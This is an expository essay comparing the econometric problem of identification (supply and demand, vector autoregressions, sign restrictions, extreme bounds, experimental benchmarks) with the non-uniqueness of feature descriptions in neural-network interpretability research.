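# Identification in econometrics and in claims about what neural networks represent

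## Identification, and why the same activations admit many descriptions

In econometrics, the branch of economics that fits models to data, a quantity is identified when the evidence and stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. If several values fit equally well, the quantity is unidentified, and collecting more of the same data does not help. Economists developed the idea in the first half of the twentieth century, while trying to infer the behaviour of buyers and sellers from records of prices and sales. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how artificial neural networks compute their outputs, face a similar problem when they try to say what the numbers inside a network represent. In both fields, many explanations can reproduce the same observations exactly, so researchers must add an assumption to single one out.

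### A market with two curves

Take a market for one good, with price p and quantity q in each week. Buyers follow a demand curve and sellers follow a supply curve:

q = 10 − p + u (demand)

q = 2 + p + v (supply)

The terms u and v, called disturbances, stand for everything else that moves buyers and sellers from week to week. They average zero. Suppose also that they are independent and have equal variance, but that the analyst does not know this. The weekly records contain only the points where the two curves cross, which are

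p = 4 + (u − v)/2 and q = 6 + (u + v)/2.

Regressing quantity on price means fitting a straight line through the scatter of points. Here it recovers neither the demand curve, which has slope −1, nor the supply curve, which has slope +1. The slope of the fitted line is cov(p, q)/var(p), and the covariance is (var u − var v)/4, which is zero in this case, so the line is flat.

With unequal variances the slope would be (var u − var v)/(var u + var v), a number between −1 and 1 that depends on which curve shifted more. If only supply shifts, the points trace out the demand curve, and if only demand shifts, they trace out the supply curve. Philip Wright spotted a real case in 1915, which Lewbel (2018) recounts in *The Identification Zoo*. The supposed demand curve for pig iron sloped upwards, because shifting demand had revealed the supply curve instead.

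No calculation on the same records can separate the curves. Koopmans (1949) showed why in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, by imagining a prankster who knows the true equations, mixes them, and presents the mixtures as the true ones. With his weights, two thirds of the demand equation plus one third of the supply equation gives a false demand curve, q = 7.33 − 0.33p + (2u + v)/3. Two fifths of demand plus three fifths of supply gives a false supply curve, q = 5.2 + 0.2p + (2u + 3v)/5. Every recorded price and quantity satisfies both false equations, and both curves slope as economic theory says they should, demand down and supply up.

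Koopmans pointed out in a footnote that knowledge about the disturbances could rule out this false pair. The mixed disturbances both contain u and v, so they are correlated, and an analyst who knew that the true ones were uncorrelated would reject the pair. In this market, that knowledge is still consistent with any pair of perpendicular lines, such as those with slopes of −2 and 0.5. Only an analyst who also knew that the disturbances had equal variances could conclude that the slopes are −1 and 1.

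Now let sellers face a cost w, say the price of fuel, which the analyst records each week. It varies independently of u and v, and it enters supply only:

q = 2 + p − w + v (supply)

The crossing points become p = 4 + (w + u − v)/2 and q = 6 + (−w + u + v)/2. From these, cov(q, w) = −var(w)/2 and cov(p, w) = var(w)/2, and dividing one by the other gives

cov(q, w)/cov(p, w) = −1,

which is the slope of demand. When fuel becomes dearer the supply curve slides along a demand curve that stays where it was, and the crossing points reveal that curve's slope.

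Koopmans identified the demand for a crop by including rainfall only in the supply equation. A mixture of the two equations can't be mistaken for the demand equation, because it would contain rainfall, which the model excludes from demand. It can still be mistaken for the supply equation, because demand contains no variable that supply lacks. To identify supply as well, the analyst needs a variable that shifts demand alone, and Koopmans suggested consumers' income.

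Economists call the assumption that w affects the quantity demanded only through the price an exclusion restriction. If buyers responded to more expensive fuel by purchasing a third of a unit more for each unit of w, at any given price, the ratio would be −0.5, and the analyst could not tell from the records that it was wrong. The analyst can check a different requirement, that w shifts supply. If it did not, both covariances would be zero and the ratio would be undefined.

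### What the terms mean

A study's estimand is the exact quantity it is meant to estimate. Here it is the slope of demand, which is how much purchases would change if the price were one unit higher and nothing else about buyers had changed. The regression slope is a different quantity, suitable for predicting q from p while the market stays as it is. Koopmans noted that prediction doesn't require knowing the separate curves until something, such as a new tax, alters one of them.

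Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict the same evidence. For Koopmans, this meant that they imply the same probability distribution of the recorded variables for every value of outside influences such as rainfall. An equivalence class is the set of all explanations that are observationally equivalent to one another, and the true curves and the prankster's curves belong to the same class. Evidence identifies an estimand if the estimand has the same value under every explanation in the class.

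Under that definition, some features of a model can be identified even when others are not. In another of Koopmans's examples, demand depends on this year's income and last year's, while supply depends on neither. The response of demand to price is unidentified, because mixing the supply equation into the demand equation produces another equation of the same form that fits the data equally well. But the ratio between the two income effects is the same in every such mixture, so the data determine how much last year's income matters relative to this year's. Economists call an estimand partially identified when the structures that fit the data equally well give a limited range of values for it.

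An identifying restriction, such as the exclusion of fuel costs from demand, removes members of the class. It is a claim about the world and may be false. A normalisation only fixes how an answer is written. For example, 2q = 20 − 2p + 2u and q = 10 − p + u describe the same demand curve, and the convention that q has a coefficient of one selects the second equation.

Whether an arbitrary choice of scale is a harmless convention or a substantive error depends on the estimand. Lewbel shows this with a model in which a response depends on a weighted sum of a person's characteristics, passed through a curve of unknown shape. Doubling every weight and stretching the curve to match leaves every prediction unchanged, so an economist who cares only about predictions can set the scale freely. But if the weighted sum is the number of dollars a person would pay for a product, an arbitrary scale gives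 the wrong amount.

Identification does not depend on sample size. Koopmans separated the two by supposing that the analyst knows the full probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample provides, and asking what would still be undetermined. In the market without fuel costs, the regression slope has a standard error of about 0.1 after 100 weeks and about 0.001 after a million. The estimate converges to 0, which is the slope of neither supply nor demand. If the records include fuel costs, and these vary as much as u and v do, the ratio has a standard error of about 0.2 after 100 weeks. It is noisier than the regression slope, but it converges to the slope of demand.

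The modern theory of identification took shape over about thirty years. Trygve Haavelmo's *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944) contained the first theory of identification for economic models with random disturbances, according to Aldrich (1994). In *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, Koopmans and Reiersol (1950) argued that the problem arises in any science that postulates a structure behind the data, and they gave it a general definition. Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, supplied a test for models with finitely many parameters. Under weak conditions, the data distinguish the true parameters from all nearby alternatives exactly when a certain matrix has an inverse. This matrix measures how sharply the probability of the data responds to small changes in the parameters.

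Lewbel counts more than two dozen terms for kinds of identification that have since come into use. He argues that econometricians mean one thing by the word, which is that what is knowable about the population, given the model, uniquely determines the parameter. The definition deliberately leaves open what counts as knowable, and the quantity of interest need not be a coefficient. In *A general theory of identification* (2020), Basse and Bojinov go further and ask whether identification requires a statistical model. The looser definitions are the ones that carry over to neural networks, where researchers are usually trying to identify a description of a computation.

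### Activations, features, probes and circuits

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before. The numbers computed at an internal layer for a given input are that layer's activations. Anyone who has the network can calculate them exactly, but calculating them does not reveal what they mean. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, published by the AI company Anthropic in 2023, says that researchers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly but not why those operations produce the behaviour they see.

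An activation with two numbers is a point on a plane, and one with several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space, or some other component of activations, that researchers take to stand for something. If activations reach far along one direction when the text is in French, and hardly at all otherwise, a researcher may call that direction a French feature. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace, and treats its meaning as a separate question that needs its own evidence.

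A probe is a classifier trained to read a property off activations. To build one for refusal, a researcher collects activations at one layer from prompts that a language model refused and prompts that it answered, then trains the classifier to tell them apart. High accuracy establishes that refusal can be read from that layer. Joshi and colleagues argue that it does not establish that the layer computes refusal, because another concept, encoded earlier in the network, may influence both the activations and the refusal. The estimand of a probe is how well a property can be decoded, but researchers often want to know how the output would change if the activations changed.

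A circuit is a part of a network claimed to produce a given behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define it as a set of neurons and connections that contains at least one path from input to output. Citing Rothenberg, they also borrow the economists' term and call an explanation of a network identifiable if it is the only valid one under fixed standards of validity. Researchers commonly test circuits by intervening on them, for instance with activation patching, which replaces some activations with those from another input. Many circuits are made up of features. Anthropic (2025) describes first finding features, the building blocks, and then describing the circuits through which they interact. With this procedure, any doubt about the features is also a doubt about the circuit.

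### Turning the axes

Suppose a layer with two neurons produces the activation (3, 1) for some input. The description "3 on the first neuron, 1 on the second" uses the neurons as axes. Turning the axes by 45 degrees makes one point along (0.71, 0.71) and the other along (−0.71, 0.71). On these axes, the same activation has coordinates (2.83, −1.41). Multiplying each coordinate by its axis and adding the results gives (2, 2) + (1, −1) = (3, 1), so the new description also reproduces the activation without error.

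There is nothing special about 45 degrees, or about keeping the axes at right angles. On axes that point along (1, 0) and (1, 1), the same activation is (2, 1). In general, write an activation as x = Dz, where the columns of D are the chosen directions and z lists the amount of each. For any matrix M that has an inverse,

x = Dz = (DM)(M⁻¹z).

For any invertible matrix M, the directions DM with the amounts M⁻¹z rebuild every activation exactly, as D with z does. There are infinitely many such matrices, and all the descriptions they produce belong to one equivalence class.

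Some of these changes are harmless normalisations, such as doubling a direction's length and halving its coefficient, reversing its sign, or reordering the directions. But turning the axes can change which inputs look alike. Suppose another input produces the activation (1, 3). On the neuron axes, the two inputs differ on the first neuron, with values of 3 and 1. On the turned axes, their coordinates are (2.83, −1.41) and (2.83, 1.41), so they match on the first axis. A researcher who took that axis for a feature would say that both inputs have it to the same degree, while a colleague working with the first neuron would say that one input has three times as much as the other.

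Feeding the network more inputs does not settle the disagreement, because both sets of axes would also fit a million further activations without error. Unlike economists, interpretability researchers can generate as many observations as their computing resources allow, so sampling error is seldom the obstacle, but the extra data does not reduce the non-uniqueness.

Training a probe does not show which axes are the right ones either. Suppose a probe reads some property from the first neuron, with weights (1, 0), so it returns 3 for the activation (3, 1). On the turned axes, a probe with weights (0.71, −0.71) also returns 3. The same conversion works for any linear probe (one that takes a weighted sum) and any invertible remixing, so the probe's accuracy is the same whichever axes are used. That accuracy can show that a property is readable from the layer, but it gives no reason to prefer the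 axes the researcher used.

Economists know this rotation problem from their own work. In the market above, once the analyst knew that the disturbances were uncorrelated, they still had to determine how far to turn a pair of perpendicular lines. The problem also appears in vector autoregressions, models that predict several economic series from their own past values. Christiano (2012) explains in *Christopher A. Sims and Vector Autoregressions* that the forecast errors in such a model are mixtures of underlying economic shocks, and that the data determine only V = CC′, where the matrix C holds the mixing weights. With two series, V contains three distinct numbers and C contains four, and turning C through any angle leaves V unchanged. Christiano normalises the variance of each shock to one, but this does not fix the angle.

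The closest precedent comes from psychology. Koopmans and Reiersol also analysed attempts to explain people's scores on a battery of tests by a few hidden abilities. Each score is a weighted sum of the abilities plus a part unique to that test, and the weights are called loadings. Any invertible remixing of the loadings, with the abilities adjusted to match, fits the scores equally well. The abilities are hidden, as features are, whereas the economist can observe the fuel price. To get a unique set of loadings, Koopmans and Reiersol had to assume that enough of them were zero, meaning that some tests do not draw on some abilities. They fixed the units and order of the abilities by normalisation, but classed the zeros as a restriction that the scores could in principle contradict.

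Preferring one set of axes to another requires a reason. Neurons are an obvious candidate because the network is built from them, but the concepts a network uses need not line up with single neurons. That worry led researchers to sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation from a few of them. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that a causal claim based on such a dictionary assumes that it recovers the network's true features and not "an arbitrary rotation" of them. The case for abandoning neurons is also in dispute. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in one standard type of layer give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do.

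Koopmans and Reiersol wrote that a researcher may choose a model based on prior knowledge of the phenomenon, and possibly for its simplicity. They said that choosing it out of a "desire for identifiability" would violate "scientific honesty".

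## Liu, Sims and Leamer on restrictions imposed to get a unique answer

Critics of the large macroeconomic models of the 1960s and 1970s mainly objected that the builders had chosen assumptions because they identified the model, a practice Koopmans and Reiersol had condemned. These models described a whole economy with dozens of equations for things such as consumption, wages and interest rates. Their builders identified each equation by leaving variables out of it, as Koopmans had done for the demand for a crop. In a linear model, exclusions can identify an equation only if it omits at least as many variables as there are other equations. Each equation in a fifty-equation model must therefore omit at least forty-nine variables, compared with one for each curve in a two-curve market.

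Model builders met this requirement easily. The FRB-MIT model, built by economists at the US Federal Reserve Board and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had over 90 variables treated as determined outside the model, but most of its equations contained no more than six or eight variables. Such equations omit more variables than identification requires, so economists call them overidentified.

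Liu (1960), in *Underidentification, Structural Estimation, and Forecasting*, disputed the usual claim that economic theory requires these omissions. He argued that theory gives reasons to include many more variables than the models contained, and that the equations would probably be underidentified with those variables restored. If the published estimates looked reasonable, that was probably only because errors from different omissions had cancelled out. Liu concluded that the best forecasts were likely to come from the reduced form, which expresses each outcome in terms of outside influences alone. In the market with fuel costs, the reduced form for price is p = 4 + (w + u − v)/2, which an analyst can fit without knowing either curve.

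### Sims's case against the exclusions

Twenty years later, Sims called Liu's arguments convincing in *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980) and added newer ones. He described the identification claimed for large models as "incredible", meaning nobody had good reason to believe the restrictions behind it.

One of Sims's objections was that modellers wrote separate equations for consumption, labour supply and the demand for assets, as if consumers, workers and savers were different people. The same household makes all these decisions together, so in principle any variable that belongs in one equation belongs in the others. Sims thought the different lists of variables came from the modellers' informal psychology and not from economics. He accepted some exclusions, such as leaving weather out of the demand equation for grain, because weather affects how much farmers produce but has little effect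 on how much people want to eat. But large models had few restrictions this sound relative to their number of equations.

Many of the exclusions were of past values, such as last quarter's price, which might appear in one equation but not in another. Sims cited work by Michio Hatanaka showing that such exclusions help identify an equation only if the economist knows in advance how far back each influence reaches. Without that knowledge, an equation needs a separate outside variable for every jointly determined variable on its right-hand side. The FRB-MIT model seemed to have plenty of outside variables, but Sims doubted that they qualified. Its builders had treated farm prices and exports as outside variables because explaining them would have taken too much work. They had done the same with federal spending and the Federal Reserve's discount rate, although policymakers plainly adjust both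 in response to the economy.

Expectations threatened even the exclusions that looked safest. American coffee drinkers do not care about the temperature in Brazil, but if they read about a frost there, they may stockpile coffee before the price rises. In the earlier market, let w measure frost damage instead of fuel costs, and suppose that buyers purchase an extra half unit for each unit of w:

q = 10 − p + 0.5w + u (demand)

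q = 2 + p − w + v (supply)

The crossing points become p = 4 + 0.75w + (u − v)/2 and q = 6 − 0.25w + (u + v)/2, so

cov(q, w)/cov(p, w) = −0.25/0.75 = −1/3.

An analyst who excludes frost from demand will report a slope of −1/3, when the true slope is −1. The records don't reveal the error. If Koopmans's prankster mixes these two equations with the same weights as before, the frost terms cancel, and the false demand curve is still q = 7.33 − 0.33p + (2u + v)/3.

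### Replies from testing and from theory

Defenders of large models could answer that overidentified equations, unlike this one, can be tested. Suppose the analyst also records shipping costs, which shift supply as much as frost does and do not affect demand. The ratio is −1 when computed from shipping costs and −1/3 when computed from frost, so at least one of the exclusions must be false, but the analyst cannot tell which. An overidentification test checks whether such estimates differ by more than chance would explain.

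Such a test can detect only disagreement between the ratios. If buyers also stockpile by the same half unit when shipping becomes more expensive, both ratios equal −1/3 and the equation passes. Liu described a similar danger in his remark about errors that cancel. A set of false exclusions can produce results that look sensible.

Another reply was to assume rational expectations, meaning that people make the best forecasts their information allows. Frost then affects demand for coffee only through the best forecast of coffee's price. An analyst who can calculate this forecast can separate stockpiling from the response to today's price, and so identify demand again. Sims credited Kenneth Wallis and Thomas Sargent, among others, with showing how to do this.

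He nevertheless thought that rational expectations undermined identification more than economists had recognised. His simplest example is a firm that must hire one period before it produces, while demand for its product shifts unpredictably. The firm's best forecast of demand is the same every period, so it always hires the same number of people. An economist watching it can't learn how its hiring would respond to a different forecast. To rule out such cases, the economist usually has to add an assumption that restricts how outside influences behave over time.

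### Useful forecasts from false restrictions

Sims conceded that the large models were useful for forecasting and for much policy analysis. In the coffee market, for example, each unit of frost raises the price by 0.75 and lowers sales by 0.25, and an analyst who accepts the false demand curve will still forecast both changes correctly.

The mistake matters when the analyst has to predict the effect of something new. Suppose the government introduces a tax of one unit on sellers. With the true curves, sales fall by 0.5, but an analyst who used the true supply curve and the false demand curve would predict a fall of 0.25. If the government had already been varying such a tax for unrelated reasons, the analyst could estimate its effect from past records without knowing either curve. Sims argued that most practical policy analysis is closer to this case, because officials usually ask what will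 happen if they change a familiar policy instrument again. He agreed that choosing between policy regimes requires a model of how expectations would change.

False restrictions can improve a forecast. Estimating every coefficient in a large model freely makes the predictions noisy, and setting some coefficients to zero may remove more error than it adds. Sims expected modellers to notice badly false restrictions because the model would fit poorly. But false restrictions that improve a forecast could still make the model useless for testing one economic theory against another.

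### Vector autoregressions

Sims proposed dropping the disputed exclusions and using a vector autoregression (VAR), which regresses each variable on past values of all the variables. He fitted one VAR for the United States and another for West Germany, each with the same six quarterly series: money, real output, unemployment, wages, prices and import prices. Each equation includes four past quarters of every series, so each VAR has 144 coefficients on past values.

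Because this model treats every series as determined within it, Sims could test restrictions that other economists had assumed. They often estimated wage and price equations as if the rest of the economy did not respond to wages and prices, an assumption he decisively rejected for both countries. VARs also forecast well. Christiano reports that many central banks now use Bayesian versions, in which a prior (what the analyst believes before seeing the data) constrains the many coefficients.

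However, to say how an unexpected change in money affects output, the economist must split the forecast errors into separate shocks, and this step has the same rotation problem. Sims wrote that "there is no unique best way" to do it.

Take two series, money and output, whose forecast errors each have variance 1 and covariance 0.5. Let a be a shock to money and b a shock to output, independent of each other and each with variance 1. One way to split the errors is

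money error = a

output error = 0.5a + 0.87b.

The mixing matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87). The variance of the output error is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 and the covariance is 0.5, as required. Another way is

money error = 0.87a + 0.5b

output error = b,

with rows (0.87, 0.5) and (0, 1). This reproduces the same variances and covariance.

The two versions have opposite causal orders. In the first, money affects output within the quarter but output does not affect money. A typical money shock therefore raises output by 0.5 immediately, and money shocks account for a quarter of the variance of the output errors. In the second, output affects money within the quarter but money has no immediate effect on output. The zero in each matrix identifies the model. It is an exclusion restriction, like leaving frost out of the demand for coffee.

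Rotating the first matrix by 30 degrees gives the second, and every rotation in between fits the data equally well. At 15 degrees the rows are (0.97, 0.26) and (0.26, 0.97), and each shock moves both series immediately. Six series can be ordered in 720 ways. Sims put money first, so that a money shock could affect all six series immediately, and put import prices last.

Economists call this triangular method a Cholesky decomposition. Those who study monetary policy often place production and prices ahead of the interest rate, arguing that they react slowly to it. Uhlig (2017), in *Shocks, Sign Restrictions, and Identification*, found this hard to defend. Prices depart from their forecasts within a month, so some firms must be reacting to some news that quickly, and he saw no reason for them to ignore news about interest rates. When he applied the method to monthly US data for 1959–2015, consumer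 prices rose after a surprise increase in interest rates and never fell back. Economists call this result the price puzzle, because few of them believe that tighter monetary policy raises prices. Uhlig offered it as an illustration and did not calculate error bands.

### Restricting only the signs

Economists may not know that an effect is exactly zero, but they often agree on its direction, so Uhlig's alternative is to assume only the direction. They can keep every rotation that gives the agreed signs and discard the rest.

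Suppose that the two series above are price and quantity instead of money and output. A demand shock should move them in the same direction, and a supply shock should move them in opposite directions. If we rotate the first matrix by an angle θ, the signs are right for any θ between 30 and 90 degrees. Across that range, the slope of supply falls from 2 to 0.5, and the slope of demand, 0.5 − 0.87 tan θ, falls from 0 to minus infinity. The sign restrictions therefore confine the slope of supply to a useful range, but the analyst learns nothing about the slope of demand beyond the negative sign already assumed.

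Researchers seldom report the whole range. *Large SVARs* (2025) describes the traditional procedure, in which researchers draw rotations at random, with every rotation equally likely, and keep those that pass the sign checks. They then report where the remaining results are concentrated. Statisticians call this uniform distribution over rotations the Haar prior, and it looks neutral.

Baumeister and Hamilton (2015), in *Sign Restrictions, Structural Vector Autoregressions, and Useful Prior Information*, showed that giving every angle equal probability makes some slopes more likely than others. In the example, half the probability falls on demand slopes between 0 and −1, and about 8 per cent on slopes steeper than −10. Someone who considered all slopes from 0 to −10 equally likely would put only a tenth of the probability between 0 and −1. More data cannot settle which distribution is right,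 because every angle in the range fits the variances and the covariance exactly.

In *Advances in Using Vector Autoregressions to Estimate Structural Magnitudes*, Baumeister and Hamilton (2020) describe traditional identification as a claim to have exact prior information. On this view, an economist who sets an effect to zero is also using a prior, and an extremely confident one. They propose that economists state their priors openly, in terms of slopes and other economic quantities, and defend them.

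Uhlig disagreed, replying that any even distribution looks uneven after a curved transformation, and that the Haar prior has the advantage that results do not depend on the order in which the researcher lists the variables. Inoue and Kilian (2020), in *The Role of the Prior in Estimating VAR Models with Sign Restrictions*, objected that the critics had calculated the supposed prior they displayed after fixing the variances and covariances at their estimated values, whereas a prior should describe beliefs held before seeing any data. That is a fair point about the displays, but it does not remove the problem in the example above, where the variances and the covariance are known and only the distribution of angles decides between one slope and another. Uhlig accepts that, with unlimited data, the prior and the final distribution coincide across the permitted range. Inoue and Kilian have since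 proposed a practical compromise. *The Conventional Impulse Response Prior in VAR Models with Sign Restrictions* (2025) explains how to report the prior, and sets out what several published studies had implicitly assumed, so that readers can judge whether they find it acceptable.

Another problem is that a mixture of shocks can satisfy restrictions meant for a single shock. Uhlig (2005) looked for surprise tightenings of monetary policy by the signs of their effects, including higher interest rates and lower prices, but could not say whether they raised or lowered output. Wolf (2018), in *SVAR (Mis-)Identification and the Real Effects of Monetary Policy Shocks*, tested the method on economies generated from standard models, so he knew the true shocks. He assumed unlimited data, so sampling error could not explain any failure.

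In these models, a monetary tightening is the only single shock that raises interest rates while lowering inflation, but a combination of favourable demand and supply shocks can do the same. Suppose that a central bank sets its rate at 1.5 times inflation plus 0.5 times output, all measured from their normal levels. If the combined shocks raise output by 4 per cent and lower inflation by 1 point, the bank raises its rate by 0.5 points without any surprise in policy. An economist who checks only the signs would accept this as a monetary tightening and conclude that tightening increases output. Wolf found that the Haar prior worsens this problem because it gives more weight to more volatile shocks, and in his models demand and supply shocks are more volatile than monetary policy shocks.

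Wolf also found ways to identify policy shocks more reliably. Assuming that the central bank raises its rate in response to higher output ruled out most of the shocks that had been mistaken for policy shocks. Using data from outside the VAR that track policy surprises also worked well. The older restriction, that policy has no immediate effect on output, guarded against the same mistake but understated the short-run effects. All these results depend on the models he used to generate the data.

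Recent work mostly adds more restrictions. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) lists many kinds, including limits on the size of effects and assumptions about the shocks in particular historical episodes, and treats them all as limits on the permitted rotations. Restrictions based on episodes are attractive because, as *Sharpening Identification in Large Structural VARs Using Narrative Restrictions* (2025) notes, theorists often agree about the immediate direction of an effect but not about its later direction. *Large Structural VARs with Multiple Sign and Ranking Restrictions* (2025) fits 35 variables at once and finds that the extra variables and restrictions tend to narrow the range of answers. That range is still only as trustworthy as the restrictions. Economists also still worry about the prior. For example, *Nonlinear fiscal multiplier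 controlling for policy and economic regimes* (2026) calls Baumeister and Hamilton's results directly relevant to its own identification choices.

### Assumptions hidden in theory

Some economists loosened their restrictions, while others tried to derive them. With dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, economists deduce the equations of the economy from assumptions about what households and firms want and know. In *The Trouble with Macroeconomics*, Romer (2016) argued that these models are no more credible than the ones Sims attacked, and that their assumptions are harder to spot.

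Romer made the point with simulated wages and hours of work. His software could not estimate supply and demand from the scatter alone. When he assumed a vertical supply curve, it returned one slope for demand, and when he assumed that the supply curve passed through the origin, it returned another. At least one of these assumptions had to be false. Romer then derived the second one from theory. He modeled a worker whose dislike of work varies at random, and assumed that the logarithm of this random term averages zero. With some algebra, this model implies that the supply curve passes through the origin. A reader who would challenge that restriction if it were stated directly may overlook it in an assumption about an average.

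Priors can hide an assumption in the same way. A tight prior on the intercept of supply will produce a precise estimate of the slope of demand, and readers may think the precision comes from the data. Romer also counted the unknowns in a system of seven variables, each depending on the other six and a constant. There are 49 coefficients and only seven averages to match, so the economist must supply 42 numbers from elsewhere, or 91 if expectations are added. These counts apply to a simplified system without past values, not to the well-known seven-variable model of Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters that he had in mind. But he also cites technical studies that found this model is not identified without its priors.

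Christiano had given a more favourable account a few years earlier. He thought that a complete theoretical model has few free coefficients, explains movements in the data through intelligible mechanisms, and allows economists to study changes of policy regime. According to him, Sims also regarded such a model as the ideal, and had proposed VARs because a credible one did not yet exist. Christiano also thought that DSGE models deserved some trust because they reproduced the responses to shocks that economists estimate from VARs. But those estimates also depend on identifying restrictions, so a match is only as convincing as the restrictions in the VAR. Christiano's answer was to impose few restrictions in the VAR, so that economists argue only about essentials. Romer preferred natural experiments, even if that meant discarding most of the data.

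### Leamer's extreme bounds

Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, accepted that economists cannot avoid doubtful assumptions and asked them to show how much their answers depend on those assumptions. He distinguished sampling uncertainty, which shrinks as the sample grows, from misspecification uncertainty, which comes from not knowing how biased the method is and does not shrink. In the coffee market, the bias is the gap of two thirds between the reported slope and the true one.

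Leamer wrote that, in practice, economists fitted many models, perhaps thousands, and published the ones they liked. His example was whether executions deter murder. The data covered 44 US states in 1950, of which 35 carried out executions. A regression of the murder rate on measures of punishment, economic conditions and social characteristics implied that each execution prevented about 13 murders, with a standard error of about 7.

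He then imagined five researchers who disagreed about which variables mattered. Each divided the list into variables that had to be in the regression and doubtful ones that might be left out. Extreme bounds analysis keeps the first group in every regression, adds the doubtful variables in any weighted combination, and records the lowest and highest estimates. In the table, negative numbers are murders prevented per execution and positive numbers are murders caused.

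| Researcher | Variables kept in every regression | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | −22.56 | −0.86 |
| Rational maximiser | Punishment and economic conditions | −15.91 | −10.24 |
| Eye for an eye | Probability of execution | −28.66 | 1.91 |
| Bleeding heart | Economic conditions | −25.59 | 12.37 |
| Crime of passion | Economic and social conditions | −17.32 | 4.10 |

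The first two researchers would find deterrence whatever they did with the doubtful variables, but the other three could find that executions increase murder. Leamer concluded that any inference about deterrence from these data was "too fragile to be believed".

Leamer's critics thought the method exaggerated the problem. McAleer and Pagan (1985), in *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, proved that the bounds depend only on a standard statistic for testing whether a group of variables can be dropped, so they add nothing to traditional methods. Choosing which variables to call doubtful is also arbitrary, just as choosing which regressions to publish is. *Sensitivity Analyses of the Deterrence Hypothesis* applied extreme bounds to well-known models of demand, production and investment in education and skills to argue that the method is flawed, and offered a sensitivity analysis guided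 by economic theory instead. The objection is reasonable, because a regression that omits an important variable is a poor reason to doubt one that includes it. But to use it, a researcher must know which variables are important, and Leamer's five researchers disagreed about that.

Leamer's bounds were too narrow in one respect. He acknowledged ignoring the possibility that states adopted the death penalty because they had many murders. Every regression behind his table leaves this out, so changing which variables were treated as doubtful could not have shown how much it mattered.

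## Credibility from research design

Leamer's table could not show why some states executed more people than others, which a reader needs to know to judge whether executions caused the difference in murder rates. In *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, Angrist and Pischke (2010) argued that economics had become more believable since Leamer wrote, mainly because economists had begun paying attention to research design. A research design is the source of variation, such as a lottery or a rule change, that a study relies on to support a causal claim.

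In the newer studies, economists explain how the variation arose. They use knowledge of the institutions involved, as well as data, to defend the assumptions their models require rather than simply making them. Angrist and Pischke called this change the credibility revolution.

Their main example of the older practice is also about the death penalty. In the 1970s Isaac Ehrlich reported that executions deterred murder, and the US Supreme Court cited his work when it allowed executions to resume in 1976. Ehrlich recognised that murders might also affect executions, so he used instruments, variables that serve the same purpose as the fuel cost in the earlier market example. His instruments were past spending on police, total government spending, population and the nonwhite share of the population.

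According to Angrist and Pischke, Ehrlich did not explain at the time why these were good instruments, and his critics mostly argued about the use of logarithms and which years to include. Angrist and Pischke would have remained unconvinced even if his results had survived every such change, because he had not isolated variation in executions that was likely to reveal their effect.

### Potential outcomes and random assignment

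Economists use potential outcomes to say exactly what such variation must provide. Jerzy Neyman introduced them in 1923 for randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin extended them to other data in the 1970s, as Imbens and Xu (2024) recount in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*. Each person has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the outcome with some treatment, and Y(0), the outcome without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes, so the data never include the effect on any one person.

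Suppose that people who go through a training programme earn $5,000 a year afterwards and would have earned $4,000 without it, while people who did not train earn $9,000. The records contain only the $5,000 and the $9,000, and comparing them suggests that training lowers earnings by $4,000. In general,

E[Y | treated] − E[Y | untreated] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | treated] + (E[Y(0) | treated] − E[Y(0) | untreated]),

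where E means an average. The first term on the right is the average effect on the people who trained, which is $1,000 here. The bracket is the gap that would have existed anyway, which is −$5,000.

If a coin toss decides who trains, the toss cannot depend on what people would have earned. The bracket is then zero on average, and the difference between the groups identifies the effect. The analyst needs to know only that a coin toss decided who trained and that people's records were collected whichever way it fell, not how age or schooling affects earnings. Some early experiments failed to get complete, accurate records. In the American negative income tax trials of the 1970s, participants dropped out and misreported their incomes. Angrist and Pischke accept that a careful study without random assignment can be more persuasive than a badly run experiment.

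Without random assignment, economists often assume unconfoundedness, which means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, whether someone receives the treatment is unrelated to what their outcome would have been without it. Economists also need overlap, which means that the data include similar untreated people for every kind of treated person.

### LaLonde's comparison with an experiment

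LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, used a randomised experiment to check how well economists could estimate the effects of training programmes without random assignment. In the mid-1970s, the National Supported Work programme gave temporary jobs and counselling to women on welfare, former addicts, former offenders and school dropouts in the United States. Its administrators chose at random which qualified applicants got a place. LaLonde compared the trainees with the applicants who were not chosen and calculated that the programme raised annual earnings by $851 for women and $886 for men, in 1982 dollars.

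He then set the rejected applicants aside and compared the trainees with people from two national surveys, as an economist without an experiment would have done. The table gives some of the estimates for men.

| Comparison group | Difference in 1978 earnings | Adjusted for age, schooling and race | Difference in earnings growth, 1975–78 | Adjusted for all recorded variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
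| Randomly rejected applicants | $886 | $798 | $847 | $662 |
| Household heads, first survey | −$15,578 | −$8,067 | $425 | −$1,228 |
| Men in general, second survey | −$8,870 | −$4,416 | $1,714 | −$805 |
| Poor men out of work, second survey | −$1,300 | $224 | −$1,637 | $1,466 |

The choice of method hardly affects the estimate when the experimental controls are used, but an economist using the survey groups could have reported almost any effect, from very harmful to very beneficial.

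A careful economist would not have trusted many of these estimates. In 1975, before any of the trainees had started the programme, the household heads earned about $19,000 and the trainees about $3,000. Adjusting for age, schooling and race still leaves a gap of $7,624. Economists now call this check a placebo test. They repeat the analysis with an outcome that the treatment cannot have affected, and any "effect" is evidence of bias.

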